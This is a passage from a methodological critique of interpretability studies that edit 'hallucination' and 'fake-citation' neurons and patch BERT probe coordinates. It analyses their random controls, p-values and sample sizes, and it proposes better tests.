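| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to 0 | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

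Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points. If they caused hallucination, suppressing them should have improved the answers. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, so any departure from normal activity seems to lower accuracy slightly.

The random baselines make the effect less convincing. On TriviaQA, changing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop. On BioASQ, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the effect that Cavus and colleagues call significant. They calculated their p-values (below 0.001 and 0.026) by comparing suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random baselines.

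The p-values are also probably too small. Each condition had 500 questions and five random seeds. An exact test on 500 questions can't give a p-value below 0.06 when the number of correct answers falls by only five, so the 0.026 probably comes from pooling the seeds. But accuracy varied by 0.3 to 0.9 points across seeds, and it would vary by about 2.2 points if each seed drew a new sample of 500 questions, so the seeds must have shared most of their questions. A pooled test would count the repeated answers to these questions as independent evidence.

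*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four datasets of medical questions. Its probes detected false answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. In the main test, changing the chosen neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests, though some had fewer than 50 false answers in the test data.

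Stronger edits didn't help either. The result is indirect evidence about L1 selection, because Vankadaru and colleagues used CETT scores to choose which neurons to edit. They also intervened mainly in one layer.

Their analysis suggests one reason such edits might fail. At different token positions, they ranked neurons by how well each one separated false from correct answers. The top 50 neurons barely overlapped between positions, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.004 to 0.032. A neuron that predicts errors at the end of the prompt may therefore carry little of the signal while the model writes its answer, and scaling it at every token would then mostly affect something else.

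### The citation experiment

Chen and colleagues report larger effects for their fake-citation neurons. They scaled the neurons for one field of a reference at a time, had the model write new references, and checked every field. The table shows accuracy on the field whose neurons they changed. In the control, they set randomly chosen neurons to zero and averaged the results over five trials.

| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to 0 | Random neurons set to 0 | Selected neurons multiplied by 4 |
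|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Suppression raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors, left it about the same for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. The average change was a gain of one point. Each condition covers only two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt, or about 100 references. The percentages for titles are consistent with 74 correct out of 97 before suppression and 82 out of 99 after. If the references were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5.7 points, about the size of the gain. This estimate is rough because references on the same topic are not independent.

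The improvement in author accuracy isn't clearly specific to the author neurons. Suppressing the year neurons raised author accuracy by 5.7 points, nearly as much as suppressing the author neurons did, and lowered year accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested the results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treating the five fields as paired observations. With five pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^5$, or 0.031, which occurs whenever all five differences have the same sign. They report this value for both amplification and random suppression, which also lowered accuracy on all five fields. When accuracy drops on every field, the p-value is the same whether the drops are 70 points or 2.

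A comparison between suppressing selected neurons and suppressing random ones also gave p = 0.062. For titles the gap is 22.9 points, but 16.4 of those come from the fall in the random control. That fall is puzzling because even the largest selected set, 224 neurons, is only 0.013% of the 1.77 million, and suppressing random neurons had almost no effect in the six-domain study. One or two of the five trials may have included a neuron that the model depends on heavily. Separate results for each trial would show whether this happened. The same control row is also used for all five fields, although the selected sets range from 30 to 224 neurons.

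Amplification had the strongest effects, and Chen and colleagues consider it the clearest evidence of a causal link. But they ran no random control for it, and it damaged fields they were not targeting. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after multiplying one field's neurons by 4:

| Neurons amplified | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
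| Title | −71.6 | −17.5 | −37.9 | −33.0 | −52.2 |
| Authors | −6.1 | −9.0 | −15.5 | −16.7 | −13.1 |
| Year | −12.5 | −5.8 | −20.8 | −11.4 | +8.2 |
| Venue | −8.9 | −5.9 | −10.6 | −9.6 | −20.9 |
| DOI | +4.1 | +6.2 | +9.2 | +11.4 | −16.5 |

Amplifying the title neurons ruined the whole reference, including every author list. Amplifying the author neurons harmed years, venues and DOIs more than it harmed authors, and amplifying the venue neurons harmed DOIs twice as much as venues. Only the DOI neurons had the effect one would expect from a specific cause, since amplifying them damaged only DOIs.

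Doubling the activations is a milder test. It lowered accuracy on the targeted field in all five cases, by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the untargeted fields. The effect may be somewhat specific to the targeted field, but single results have a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so confirming this would require a larger sample. Chen and colleagues also drew the ten topics at random from the full list of 50, so the test probably included topics they had used to select the neurons.

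### Patching that stops at the probe

The largest ratios between the effects of selected and random features come from the BERT study. Blicharz and Grunwald replaced a human text's selected coordinates with those of an AI text from the same domain and checked whether their separate L2 probe changed its prediction from human to AI. The prediction changed for 1.1 to 8.2% of texts, depending on the generator, 10 to 16 times as often as with random sets of the same size. Replacing the selected coordinates of AI texts with human values changed the prediction less often, for 0.7 to 5.7% of texts, or 7 to 12 times the random rate.

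Mean ablation of the same coordinates barely lowered the probe's accuracy, except for Cohere, where it fell by about one point. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase".

However, they edited stored activations and gave them straight to the probe, so BERT never processed the changed values. In a real intervention, changing a coordinate in layer 1 would affect all later layers, but here layers 2 to 12 kept their original values. The experiment therefore tests which coordinates the L2 probe relies on. It provides no evidence about what BERT uses, and BERT had no output for detecting AI text.

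Because the probe is linear, simple arithmetic gives the effect of a patch. The log-odds of "AI" change by

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,(x_j^{\text{donor}} - x_j^{\text{target}})$$

where $S$ is the set of patched coordinates and $w_j$ are the L2 probe's weights. In one example, replacing 62 coordinates raised the probability of "AI" from 0.007 to 0.654, a change of about 5.6 in log-odds. The high ratios to random sets mean that the coordinates an L1 probe selects also contribute more than average to an L2 probe trained on the same task, which is hardly surprising.

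The same arithmetic explains part of why injecting the signal has a larger effect than erasing it. Patching moves a human text's selected coordinates, on average, from the human mean to the AI mean. Mean ablation moves them only to the overall mean, which is half as far when the classes are balanced. Ablation also lacks the random variation that comes with a donor text, and some of the predictions it changes go from wrong to right. The signal may well be redundant, as the small drops suggest, but patching would flip more predictions than ablation even if it were not.

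### What a convincing test needs

Random control neurons should resemble the selected neurons in everything except their link to the label. Cavus and colleagues drew theirs from the same layers, but controls should also match in activation size, because setting a neuron to zero removes more from the layer's output if its contribution is large. An L1 penalty on raw CETT scores favours neurons with large scores, so zeroing the selected neurons may have a larger effect than zeroing a uniformly random set for that reason alone. With 99 matched sets, researchers could report where the selected set's effect ranks among all 100.

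Another control is to change unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues proposed this control but did not run it. If changing the correlated neurons has the same effect as changing the selected ones, the model may use the signal they share, but the selected neurons have no special role in it. If changing the selected neurons has an effect but changing the correlated ones does not, the evidence that the model uses those particular neurons is much stronger.

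Researchers should choose the neurons, the penalty and the scaling factor on one set of topics and measure the effect on different topics. This rules out choosing the penalty partly by how well the model performs under suppression, as Gao and colleagues did. The test set would also need about 600 independent references per condition, six times as many as Chen and colleagues had, to give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 6.5 points in title accuracy.

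One can check for general damage by measuring the edited model's accuracy on unrelated tasks and how well it predicts ordinary text. Valid formatting is too weak a check. In the citation experiment, 99% of the outputs produced under amplification were still valid JSON, even though amplifying the title neurons left only 4.7% of titles correct. Amplification also needs its own control, in which randomly chosen neurons are scaled by the same factor.

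Suppressing a single neuron may show no effect even when the model uses the signal it carries. If neuron A has nine near-copies that affect the output equally, suppressing A removes only a tenth of the group's combined effect, which a study of normal size would probably miss. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal, researchers should suppress the whole group and compare the result with that of suppressing matched groups of the same size.
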